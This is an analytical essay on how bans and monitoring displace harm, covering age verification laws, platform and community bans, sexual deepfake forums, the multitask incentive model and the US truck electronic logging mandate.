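Most internet users can easily switch to another website, unlike students, few of whom can choose who runs their exam. Relocation means doing the same thing on another platform or with another tool. The platform people leave then records fewer incidents, even though the behavior continues elsewhere.

The harm that remains depends on how much of the activity continues after the move and how harmful it is in its new setting. If a share m of the activity continues, and each act does k times as much harm as before, then

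harm after the move / harm before the move = m × k

A ban that halves the activity reduces harm unless each remaining act becomes at least twice as harmful. Researchers can often estimate how much activity remains (m) by counting posts or hours. They rarely have a direct measure of how harmful each act is (k), so many use software that scores text for toxicity, roughly how rude or hateful it is. These scores can miss a politely worded post that gives out a victim's home address.

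### Age checks on pornography sites

Twenty-five US states have passed laws since 2023 requiring pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults, for example by checking identity documents. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, responded by blocking all visitors in nearly all of those states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open.

In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) measured what users did after Pornhub closed in their state. They used browsing records from about 550,000 American adults who had installed tracking software from Comscore, a market research company. They compared people in states where Pornhub had closed with people in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after.

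The main advantage of these records is that Comscore knows where its panel members live. Many users get around a local block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be elsewhere. Most web traffic datasets would count the visit in the wrong state, but Comscore still counts it in the right one.

Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, while time on all adult sites fell by only 8%. Brown and colleagues then examined the 25 largest sites, which make up about three-quarters of the total. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on those sites.

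| Hours | What happened | Closest response |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Stayed on sites that never restricted access | None needed |
| 30 | Continued on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs | Disguise |
| 10 | Moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | Relocation |
| 10 | Ended | Stopping |

An official who judged the law by local traffic to the restricted sites would greatly overestimate its effect. VPN users would appear to be in other states, so almost all of the 50 hours on those sites would seem to have disappeared, when only 10 had. The official would also miss the 50 hours spent on sites that the law had never affected in practice.

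The estimate for VPNs is less certain than the others, because Comscore does not record VPN use. Brown and colleagues infer it from the time that people in the affected states still spent on restricted sites. This inference is reasonable for Pornhub, because almost nobody in these states could get in by proving their age. But Pornhub accounts for only about 14 of the 30 hours. The other 16 or so were spent on sites that had introduced some kind of restriction, and some of those visitors may have shown their ID instead of using a VPN.

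Brown and colleagues expect such visitors to be few because, they say, Pornhub made up the vast majority of time on restricted sites, but its share was 59% by their own figures. They also classified sites partly by checking which ones were accessible in May 2026, more than a year after their browsing data ended, so some sites may have introduced restrictions too late to affect the results. The 30 hours are best read as an upper estimate of VPN use.

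Almost all the time that users moved to other sites went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to the more than 200,000 smaller sites in their data, although critics of age checks often warn that they will drive people to obscure and more dangerous sites. Users had little reason to look further while two large and familiar alternatives were still open. A law that every large site obeyed might have a different effect.

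Comscore's panel data exclude private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, though Pornhub says that 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. More importantly, the laws are meant to protect children, and the panel includes only adults. The indirect evidence about children conflicts. People aged 18 to 24 cut their time on adult sites less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. Yet the fall was larger on computers in households with children than in those without.

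*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google searches to study state age verification laws. It compared each state with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of states without such a law, to estimate how searches would otherwise have changed. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest compliant site were down 51%. Searches for the largest noncompliant site were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%.

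The fall and the rise are almost equal, but they are percentages of different totals, so they don't show that nearly everyone switched sites. If the compliant site had 100 searches at first and the other had 50, the total would fall from 150 to about 123. If both had 100, it would hardly change. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, an earlier version of the study (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), explains that Google Trends reports interest on a relative scale, so the search data can't show which example is closer to what happened. The data also don't include users' ages.

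Searches for VPNs are also a poor measure of VPN use, because someone can search once, install a VPN and use it for years. The searches do show that people were looking for ways around the laws, and the direction of all three changes agrees with the browsing data. The browsing data are much better for estimating how much activity remained.

VPN use by adults may not predict what children do. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) reviewed age verification and found mixed evidence that people move to less safe services. Adults in some places have taken up VPNs in large numbers, but the centre found no evidence that children have done the same.

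### Australia's age limit for social media

Australia has tried a similar restriction aimed directly at children. Since 10 December 2025, certain social media companies have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, considers ten platforms covered, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Children who keep an account face no penalty.

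The regulator's first evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), followed 803 children aged 10 to 15. They and their parents answered questions shortly before or around the start of the ban and again three to four months later.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
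| Used Pinterest, which the ban did not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used BeReal, which the ban did not cover | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. Children can watch videos on some platforms without logging in, or borrow an account from a parent, sibling or friend. A count of closed accounts would overstate the change in use, much as the change in local traffic to Pornhub overstates the change in viewing.

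Evasion explains only part of the continued use. Among children who still had accounts, 50.2% said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, which is a failure of enforcement, and 18.2% said that a platform had estimated their age wrongly, which is ordinary detection error. 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over, though some of them may have done so when they first signed up. Children could give more than one reason. Few mentioned VPNs, but VPN use may rise if the platforms start checking properly.

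Some children also seem to have taken up other apps, but the numbers are small. Pinterest gained about five percentage points and BeReal two. Reddit and Kick also gained users, although eSafety considers both covered by the ban. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that children's use of AI chatbots showed no statistically significant change.

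The share of children using messaging platforms at least daily grew more, from 40.5% before the ban to 52.3% after it, according to *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. The centre's Social Media Lab, eSafety's academic partner in the evaluation, sees the rise as an early sign that children are moving elsewhere.

The pattern by gender does not fit that explanation very well. Only girls sent messages significantly more often, and they used social media as often as before. Boys used social media less often but showed no significant increase in messaging. If children were replacing social media with messaging, we would expect the same children to show both changes.

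The study had no comparison group of children outside the ban, so some of these changes could have happened anyway. The second survey also took place at a different time of year, when the children were a few months older. Children tend to use social media more as they grow up, so the ban may have reduced use by slightly more than the survey suggests. A separate Australian study also found that most under-16s (more than 85%) were still using restricted platforms, some through shared or alternative accounts, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*.

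All these figures measure access rather than harm. A child who watches YouTube without an account may see much the same videos, but strangers cannot message her there. The second survey covered problematic use and wellbeing, and found little or no change for most children. It did not cover most other online harms, which eSafety plans to include in a later survey.

The proportion of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Some children may have started hiding their use, or some parents may have assumed that the ban was working and stopped checking. Either way, this may create a new risk, because parents who do not know that their child is on a platform are less likely to notice when something goes wrong there.

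### Communities that Reddit banned

Platforms sometimes ban a whole community instead of checking individual users. People rather than automated monitors usually make these decisions, but the bans provide some of the best evidence on what happens when users with a shared interest have to move elsewhere.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two communities that left Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums. r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, was known for racist posts and harassment. In February 2020, Reddit stopped most of its members from posting. Reddit had banned the other forum, r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. Leaders of both communities set up their own websites and encouraged members to follow.

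The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They found that far fewer people took part on the new sites, but those people wrote a great deal.

| Community | People posting on Reddit | People posting on new site | Posts on Reddit | Posts on new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

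The number of people posting fell by 52% in one community and 87% in the other. Total posts fell by only 10% in the first and rose by 15% in the second.

The paper's main finding is that moderation greatly reduced posting. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report falls in daily posts equal to 55% of the earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels. The totals above seem to contradict this because the researchers measured the immediate drop below the existing trend. r/Incels had been growing quickly, so it would probably have had many more posts if Reddit had left it alone. Posting on the new Trump site started low but surged after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. When the researchers left out the weeks after the killing, the recovery disappeared.

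The bans therefore probably held both communities back, though the new sites soon had nearly as many posts as the old forums, or more. The lasting change may have been in recruitment, because people can come across a forum by chance while browsing Reddit but need a reason to visit a separate website. Immediately after the moves, the Trump community gained about 78 fewer newcomers a day than expected, and the incel community about 215 fewer.

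The average member posted more often on the new sites, mostly because casual members had dropped out. To test whether the bans had energised people, the researchers matched 8,651 users of the Trump sites and 286 users of the incel sites to Reddit accounts with the same username. These users had been unusually active on Reddit, and the typical one posted about 43% less after leaving r/The_Donald and 31% less after leaving r/Incels.

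The most active matched users cut their posting to about a quarter of its earlier level, while the least active became two to four times as active. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues take this as evidence that the moves did not inflame a dedicated core. Some of the change is probably regression to the mean, because people selected for posting a lot in one period tend to post less in the next, with or without a ban.

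Among the Trump community's posts that mentioned its usual targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 42% immediately after the move. Users who moved also became more toxic themselves, so the rise was not just due to milder members leaving. The researchers found no significant change in toxicity in the incel community.

The formula for remaining harm gives very different results for r/The_Donald depending on which fall in posts is used. With the immediate 55% fall, toxic posts would drop to 0.45 × 1.42, or 64% of their earlier number. With the 10% fall over four months, they would rise to 0.90 × 1.42, or 128%. The second result is probably too high, because the jump in toxicity faded over time and may not apply to posts on other subjects, but the number of toxic posts could still plausibly have risen or fallen.

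Even an accurate count of toxic posts would not measure how much harm the community did. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would be an improvement if users posted half as much but were 10% more toxic, because little is known about how the amount of posting or its toxicity relates to real-world harm. A slur on a site that only sympathisers read may hurt fewer people than the same slur on Reddit, but a small, isolated group may be more likely to plan violence.

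### From Twitter to Gettr

Moving to another platform can make people less abusive if their targets stay behind. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) studied Gettr, a platform similar to Twitter that attracted many right-wing users. It compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had suspended with 1,588 who were still on Twitter.

On an average day, 53% of the suspended users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of those who could still use Twitter. But the two groups posted similar content on Gettr, with no significant difference in toxicity. Those who used both platforms had a higher median toxicity score on Twitter (0.09) than on Gettr (0.04).

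Mekacher and colleagues think this is because these users had opponents to argue with on Twitter. Their tweets were more toxic when they mentioned other accounts, especially accounts whose posts they tended to comment on rather than share. Gettr had few such opponents. This suggests that k can be less than one when the harm is abuse aimed at people who do not move to the new platform with the abuser.

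The study could not test this for the banned users because it did not include their old tweets. Those users may have been much more toxic on Twitter than the users it did not ban. Less abuse also does not necessarily mean less danger. Mekacher and colleagues found changes in the structure of Gettr's Portuguese-language network before the riots in Brasília in January 2023, and they warn that poorly regulated platforms may threaten democracy. The timing suggests a possible link, but it does not establish that activity on Gettr contributed to the riots.

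### Kiwi Farms

A community with its own website is harder to remove, because no single platform controls its content. Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members have organised harassment, particularly of transgender, autistic and disabled people, for about a decade. In August 2022, someone from the forum sent police a false report that led them to raid the home of a Canadian trans activist. She then started a campaign to persuade technology companies to stop serving the site.

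On 3 September, Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum from attacks designed to overload it. Several other companies then withdrew their services, including some of the largest internet carriers. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracked the results using more than 10 million forum posts, along with Telegram messages and estimates of web traffic.

At first the publicity increased visits, by about 50% at the peak. As the forum's web addresses failed one after another, traffic moved between them. Members also turned to the forum's Telegram channels, and at times the forum and these channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. When the site came back, most of this activity returned to it. Posting on Lolcow Farm, its main competitor, did not rise significantly.

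By the end of 2022, the forum had stabilized at roughly half its earlier number of posts, active users and visits. A researcher who looked at only one platform in late September would have seen either no activity at all on the forum or rapid growth on Telegram, and both changes were largely temporary. This later drop of about half is a better estimate of the campaign's effect, though it covers only a few months.

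Vu and colleagues report that about 87% of casual members left, while half the core members stayed. These percentages exaggerate the campaign's effect because they include everyone who had posted since 2013, many of whom had probably lost interest years earlier. The figures still support the weaker conclusion that committed members were much more likely than casual ones to post after the disruption.

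The forum also gained nearly 1,500 apparent newcomers. For the first two weeks, their posts scored about two to two and a half times as high for toxicity and attacks on people's identity as their later posts or those of existing members. Existing members also became more toxic for a few days when the campaign began.

The harm that matters most here happens away from the forum, when members threaten victims or send police to their homes. Vu and colleagues had no data on that. If a small number of dedicated members carry out most of the harassment, halving the number of posts might hardly reduce it. But if those members depend on a large audience for encouragement and information, the harassment might fall by more than half.

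### Public attention to banned influencers

A ban's largest effect may be on people who read or watch but never post. Counting posts on a new platform can miss this effect, as well as followers who scatter across many sites. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, therefore measured how often people looked up banned influencers on Google and Wikipedia.

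A study of 165 bans of 101 influencers compared those whom platforms had just banned with others who would be banned later. Twelve months after a ban, attention to the influencers was 63% lower than expected on Google (95% confidence interval 46 to 75%) and 43% lower on Wikipedia (24 to 57%). Temporary bans also reduced attention. The effect was considerably smaller for influencers who had been the most prominent a year before their ban.

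This is good evidence that most influencers do not take their whole audience with them. The measure also works without knowing where followers have gone, because anyone can look a person up from anywhere. But it works better for the general public than for devoted fans, since a fan who visits the influencer's new channel every day has no need to search for his name or read his Wikipedia entry. Searches may therefore undercount the remaining followers, who may also be the ones he influences most.

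The comparison is valid only if attention to the two groups would have followed similar trends without a ban. Platforms often ban people after a scandal, when attention to those people is unusually high and likely to fall anyway. Using people who were banned later as the comparison group reduces this problem but may not remove it, because their own scandals had not happened yet.

### Sexual deepfakes after MrDeepfakes closed

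The influencer study suggests that losing a platform can greatly reduce someone's reach. The evidence is less encouraging for sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people made without their consent. Many people can make these and post them on any site that accepts them.

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and required platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sharing them, shut down after a service provider withdrew. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other forums: a 4chan board where people request sexual images, and two pornography forums that the researchers call Website A and Website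 B to avoid sending them visitors.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built a synthetic control for each forum section they expected to contain deepfakes. They combined other pornographic sections of the same forum so that the combined activity matched that section's activity before 28 April, then compared the two over the following 23 weeks. They defined a new contributor as someone who had not posted for at least two months.

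| Section | Measure | Weekly difference from control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.04 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.04 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.02 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 0.02 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.54 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.17 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.10 |

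To calculate p-values, the researchers repeated the analysis on each comparison section as if it had been the one affected. The deepfake section on Website A departed from its control more than any of the other 26 sections did, which gives a p-value of 1/27. The 4chan board also ranked first, but with only nine usable comparisons, its p-value could not have been lower than 0.10.

The increases are substantial on two of the forums. Website A's deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole study, and the 4chan board about 10,000. On Website B, the extra 103 posts compare with an average of about 900. The researchers also read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, and 86.1% were requests for deepfakes. The new law and the closure therefore did not quickly suppress deepfakes on these forums.

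It is much less certain that they caused the increases. Posting on Website A began to rise above its control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law, or reacted to a British deadline for online platforms that month. Better AI tools may also have contributed to the increases by making deepfakes easier to produce. The comparison sections contained mostly ordinary pornography, so they would not show this growth. 4chan was also offline for 11 days in April, which makes its results harder to interpret.

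The size of the increase also suggests that displaced MrDeepfakes users were not the main cause. MrDeepfakes recorded 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors in about seven years, or around 134 posts a week. Even if all of its contributors had moved to Website A and kept posting at that rate, they would account for less than a fifth of the extra 737 posts a week. The share could be higher if MrDeepfakes was busier in its final years, or if people who had only watched videos there started posting elsewhere. The researchers did not follow individual users, so they could not tell how many came from the closed site.

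Closing MrDeepfakes achieved little if its users moved to other sites. But if deepfakes were growing everywhere for other reasons, the closure could have reduced the total even though posts on these three forums increased. To estimate the net effect, researchers would need to subtract the activity that disappeared with MrDeepfakes and look for its former users on other sites.

Earlier closures give some reason to expect relocation. MrDeepfakes itself opened about a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum in 2018. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also describe research on two large sex-advertising sites that stopped operating that year, around the time of new American laws against sex trafficking. Within months, foreign sites outside the reach of American law carried many more advertisements.

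The harm per post may also differ between sites. MrDeepfakes was known for videos of celebrities, whereas most of the 4chan requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom users often described as wives, girlfriends, classmates or colleagues. A fake image of a classmate may reach far fewer people than one of a film star, but those people are more likely to know her. Adding up posts from the two sites as if each did equal harm would be misleading.

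### Banned image models

A deepfake maker also needs a tool, and many use open-weight image models, which they can download and run on their own computers. Civitai, a site for AI-generated images and models long associated with sexual deepfakes, changed its content policies in April 2025. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say it did so in anticipation of greater scrutiny. They also cite its turn to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment companies withdrew as an example of adaptation to financial pressure.

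When a site removes a model, people who have already downloaded it still have their copies. They can upload it to another host, give it to friends or keep using it in private. Because one copy is enough to make a model available again, relocation is easier than it was for the Reddit communities, which had to persuade thousands of people to move together.

Banning image-generation models from a large site may still help if it makes them harder to find. Casual users may depend on the site's search function and example images, as many newcomers to r/Incels probably depended on Reddit. They may give up when a model disappears, while someone determined to make images of a particular woman keeps looking. The number of models that reappear on another host would be a poor measure of how many people give up or keep looking, because a few popular models can produce more images than thousands that nobody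 uses.

Companies that run commercial AI services can see the requests users send them, although a user can spread a task across several services. Someone who runs an image model on his own computer sends no requests to a company, so no platform can record the images he makes unless he posts them.

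## Workplace monitoring and the shift to unmeasured risks

Employees usually cannot move their work to a platform with fewer checks, but they can change how they do it. Employers and regulators measure only parts of a job, such as hours driven, calls made or money in the till. Substitution occurs when workers improve on those parts by taking more risks elsewhere, so that one harm falls while an unmeasured one rises.

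A monitor's record can stay accurate when people replace the monitored behavior with another, unlike when they disguise it. A truck driver who stops exceeding the legal limit on driving hours does spend less time at the wheel, but whether the roads are safer depends on what he does instead.

### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives the standard economic account of this problem. It opens with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Earlier models usually treated a job as a single task, so they could not represent the opponents' worry.

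In a simple version of the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into a measured task (t₁) and an unmeasured one (t₂). Her pay is

pay = β + α × (measured performance)

where β is a fixed wage and α is the strength of the incentive. A fine for each recorded violation works in much the same way as a bonus, because it also makes good performance on the measured task worth more to her.

Effort has a personal cost, C(t₁, t₂). She increases t₁ until one more unit would cost her as much as it earns. Nobody pays her for t₂, but Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly, so she still does some of it. If the two tasks compete for her time or attention, working harder on the measured task makes the other more of a burden, and she cuts back on it. Let k be the amount of unmeasured effort she gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. (In the paper's notation, k =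 C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio of second derivatives of the cost function.) If an extra unit of effort is worth B₁ to the employer on the measured task and B₂ on the unmeasured one, the incentive is worth having only if

B₁ > k × B₂

Suppose a teacher spends ten hours a week on skills that the test covers and ten on skills that it doesn't. After the school introduces a bonus for test scores, she spends 14 hours on tested skills and eight on the rest. Two of the four extra hours come from her free time and two from untested teaching, so k is 0.5. If both kinds of teaching are equally valuable, her pupils gain the equivalent of two hours. If an hour of untested teaching is worth three times as much, they lose the equivalent of two hours (4 − 6). Test scores improve equally in both cases, so the school cannot use them to determine whether pupils gained or lost overall.

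In the extreme case, where k is 1, effort moves freely between tasks, and any reward for the measured task draws all the effort away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage with no incentive. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing a renovation on time. Such a bonus would draw effort away from courtesy and attention to detail, which are harder to check than punctuality.

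k can also be negative. If doing one task makes the other easier, an incentive for the measured task improves both. The model therefore doesn't predict that monitoring will always increase unmeasured harm. It predicts that the result depends on how the tasks compete.

*The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports a field experiment in a call centre that shows the kind of side effect the model describes, though the experiment changed pay rather than monitoring. It covered more than 6,500 calls to donors by more than 80 workers. Paying workers based on their performance relative to colleagues raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage. Some of this misbehaviour goes beyond neglecting an unmeasured task, because under relative pay a worker gains directly when a colleague does badly.

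### Electronic logs in American trucks

Trucking is the best-documented case of possible substitution under automated monitoring. American rules generally allow a truck driver 11 hours of driving in a shift, and most long-distance drivers are paid by the mile, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. On 18 December 2017, the US Department of Transportation began requiring nearly all of them to use electronic logging devices. The department had estimated that the change would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

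The logs record working time, but the mandate added no check on how people drive. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, averaging 60 miles an hour, would have to average more than 65 to cover the same distance in 11. Andrew Balthrop, a researcher who studied the mandate, told Lockridge (*ELD Mandate*, 2022) that a device showing a driver he has 20 minutes left gives him a reason to rush.

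*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) uses data on about four million roadside inspections, and on all crashes serious enough for federal records, from January 2017 to the start of September 2018. According to the University of Arkansas's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, the comparison group was eight large carriers that had installed electronic logs years earlier. The mandate changed little for those firms, so their figures should also reflect anything that affected all trucking, such as the economy.

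Enforcement was light until 1 April 2018 and strict afterwards. FreightWaves' *Recent study finds ELD mandate had no significant impact on crash rates* gives these figures from the researchers' earlier working paper:

| | Before | Light enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections finding an intentional hours violation, all carriers | 6% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Same, single-truck carriers | 10.7% | 8% | 6% |
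| Same, large carriers | 0.85% | 0.89% | 0.75% |
| Unsafe-driving violations, single-truck carriers | – | +22.7% | +35.3% |
| Same, large carriers | – | −1.8% | +5.5% |
| Crashes per week, all carriers | 1,717 | 1,912 | 1,703 |

Supply Chain Dive reports that hours violations fell to 2.5%, but the 2.9% figure is probably right because it matches the 51.7% fall reported in Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Truck Accidents, Study Says* (2019).

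The mandate clearly improved compliance with the hours rules, mostly among small carriers. These carriers also had the largest increase in unsafe driving, such as speeding, frequent lane changes and following too closely, and their crashes did not fall. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, published in MHL News, compares roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018 and finds that weekly crashes rose 11.6% among single-truck carriers, while large carriers had a slight drop that was not statistically significant. Small carriers still showed no improvement relative to large ones after adjustment for freight volumes and the number of registered carriers.

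*Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, a 2019 working paper by Scott, Balthrop and Miller, reached the same main findings as the version published in 2021 but explained them differently. In 2019 the researchers described drivers making up for lost productivity, while in 2021 they drew on criminology and called the change offence displacement. In both versions, they say only that crashes "may have increased".

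The size of the rise in unsafe driving is less certain. The university's summary of the published paper gives an increase of 26% for single-truck carriers. The working paper reports 35.3% under strict enforcement, and the article in MHL News reports 43.4%, from 248 violations a week to 356. The MHL News figure simply compares counts, so it would rise if more people started one-truck businesses, even if nobody drove differently. By the same method, the increase for large carriers was 6.5%. The published 26% is the safest figure to use, though all three sources show an increase.

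### How strong the evidence for substitution is

The results fit substitution well because unsafe driving rose most among the carriers whose hours violations fell most. But a comparison between groups of carriers cannot show that the same drivers gave up long hours and started speeding. New drivers could account for part of the rise.

The number of recorded unsafe-driving violations also depends on the chance of detection (d). The Department of Transportation says officials can review electronic logs faster, which frees them for other enforcement, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*. If officers used that time to look for dangerous driving, they would have recorded more of it even if drivers had not changed their behavior. This probably isn't the main explanation, since officers on the road usually notice speeding before they look at a log.

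Crash counts are less affected by this problem, but they are too noisy to settle the matter. The department's forecast of 1,844 fewer crashes a year comes to about 35 a week, or 2% of the weekly total before the mandate. The weekly total rose by 11% under light enforcement, which covered most of one winter. A benefit as small as the department predicted would be hard to detect in such figures, so they are much stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

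Some critics told the researchers they should have counted only crashes caused by fatigue. Balthrop replied that such crashes are hard to measure and are only part of what matters. The second point is more relevant here, because a count of fatigue crashes would show complete success even if each one the mandate prevented were replaced by a crash caused by speeding.

In another reply, *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, Heller and Sanner, officials of the Truckload Carriers Association, argue that the mandate is working as intended and that the hours rules themselves need reform. The devices do enforce the hours rules, but the department also justified the devices by forecasting fewer crashes, so it is fair to judge them by crashes as well.

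The mandate had benefits that violation counts don't measure. Some drivers told the department that electronic logs had stopped dispatchers from pushing them to drive beyond the limit.

### An analysis that found less speeding

Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, reached the opposite conclusion about speeding. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement began with the eight months after and found "a very dramatic decrease in speeding violations" across the industry, according to CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*. He did not dispute the researchers' findings on crashes.

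Bryan's analysis can show whether the industry as a whole had fewer speeding violations, but it is a poor test of the mandate's effect. It has no comparison group, and it compares August to March with April to November, so the weather and traffic were different. The mandate was also already in force for more than three months of his "before" period. The study by Scott and colleagues can show whether the carriers most affected by the mandate did worse than the others, but not whether total speeding rose.

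Both could be right if speeding fell at most firms and rose among owner-drivers. Some conflict would remain, because the working paper also reports more speeding across fleets of all sizes once enforcement became strict. CCJ's article gives no percentages for Vigillo's result, so the size of the disagreement is unclear.

Bryan's explanation fits the multitask model. He credits telematics, tracking systems that carriers often buy with electronic logs and that can report a truck's speed to the office. He says drivers slow down when the company can see their speed, but an owner-driver has no office checking on him. If Bryan is right, speeding fell at companies that had started measuring it, while the increase was among single-truck carriers, where nobody was measuring it.

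An obvious remedy is to measure or limit speed as well. Balthrop warned that speed limiters could have side effects, because motorists stuck behind two slow trucks get angry and may be unable to pass safely. Part of the new risk would then come from people the limiter does not control.

Later figures have not resolved the question. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023, but this series starts after the mandate took effect. The department told Congress that it could not separate the mandate's effect on safety from the effects of new hours rules in 2020, pandemic exemptions and a new register of drug and alcohol violations.

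### Drivers who falsify electronic logs

Some of the improvement in recorded hours may come from falsified logs. Electronic logs are harder to falsify than paper ones, but an official quoted by Transport Topics says that people often tamper with the devices without detection, which lets drivers far exceed the limits. FreightWaves' *FMCSA told to strengthen ELD requirements* describes a crash in Virginia in December 2022 that killed three people. Federal investigators found that the probable cause was fatigue from too much driving, and that fake logs had contributed.

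Since 1 April 2026, inspectors in North America have been able to order a driver off the road for ten hours if they find evidence of log tampering. Oregon alone had done this to 283 drivers by 17 May, according to Overdrive's *Oregon DOT puts 283 ELD cheats out-of-service*. This count is a poor guide to how common tampering is, partly because inspectors in many other states were still learning to recognise it, and it doesn't show how much of the fall in 2018 was false. But a driver with a convincing fake log counts as compliant, so recorded violations now understate illegal hours by an unknown amount.

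A carrier could also avoid the mandate by using older vehicles, since trucks with engines from before 2000 are exempt. Scott and colleagues suggest researching this possibility. This would be relocation, and it could cause further harm if the older trucks were less reliable.

### Rule-breaking that monitoring provokes

Monitoring may also make people behave worse without displacing any harm. *Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) argues that workers under surveillance feel less responsible for what they do, because someone else seems to be in charge of keeping them honest. The researchers' summary, which EQ Consultants reposted as *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*, describes two studies.

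In a survey of more than 100 American employees, those whose employers monitored them were more likely to report things like taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, damaging property and stealing equipment. This could mean that employers install monitoring where staff already misbehave, so the researchers ran an experiment with another 200 employees, who worked on a series of tasks and had an opportunity to cheat. The half who had been told they would be under electronic surveillance cheated more.

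The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, but it is far from an ordinary job because the participants had no career to protect and no long relationship with the employer. "Deviance" is also a very broad category. Thiel told Brink News that it ranges from sabotage and theft to being late or not working very hard. An increase in lateness would matter much less than an equal increase in theft, but a combined score doesn't distinguish between them.

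Monitored employees who felt their employer treated them fairly were less likely to lose their sense of agency, and so less likely to act against their own standards. Advisory Board (2022) quotes the researchers' warning that monitoring can increase "the very behaviors that these systems are meant to deter".

This is a backfire rather than displacement, because it creates harm that would not have happened without the monitor. It can affect people who had never wanted to break a rule, and it can increase the act that the monitor records. If recorded violations rise after a manager installs a monitor, the cause might therefore be better detection, worse behaviour or both.

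The two explanations are hard to tell apart in aggregate data. Truck drivers who resented the new devices might have driven more recklessly out of anger, which would look the same as substitution. But substitution predicts speeding mainly among drivers who are paid by the mile and are close to running out of hours, while a backfire should also appear among drivers on a fixed salary who never come near the limit. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More flexible hours would reduce the pressure to rush, but might do little for a driver who feels his employer doesn't trust him.

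### Evidence that monitoring deters

Other workplace studies find that monitoring does reduce misconduct. In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) ran an experiment at a telemarketing company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations to a non-profit organisation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* gives the number of employees as 768. Callers could cheat by reporting a pledge that nobody had made, and the company checked by phoning some of the supposed donors.

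The researchers varied how much of the checking for false pledges callers could see, while the company kept measuring false pledges in the background. This let them count cheating separately from the monitoring that callers were responding to. If they had relied only on the visible checks, recorded cheating could have fallen after a cut in monitoring while real cheating rose.

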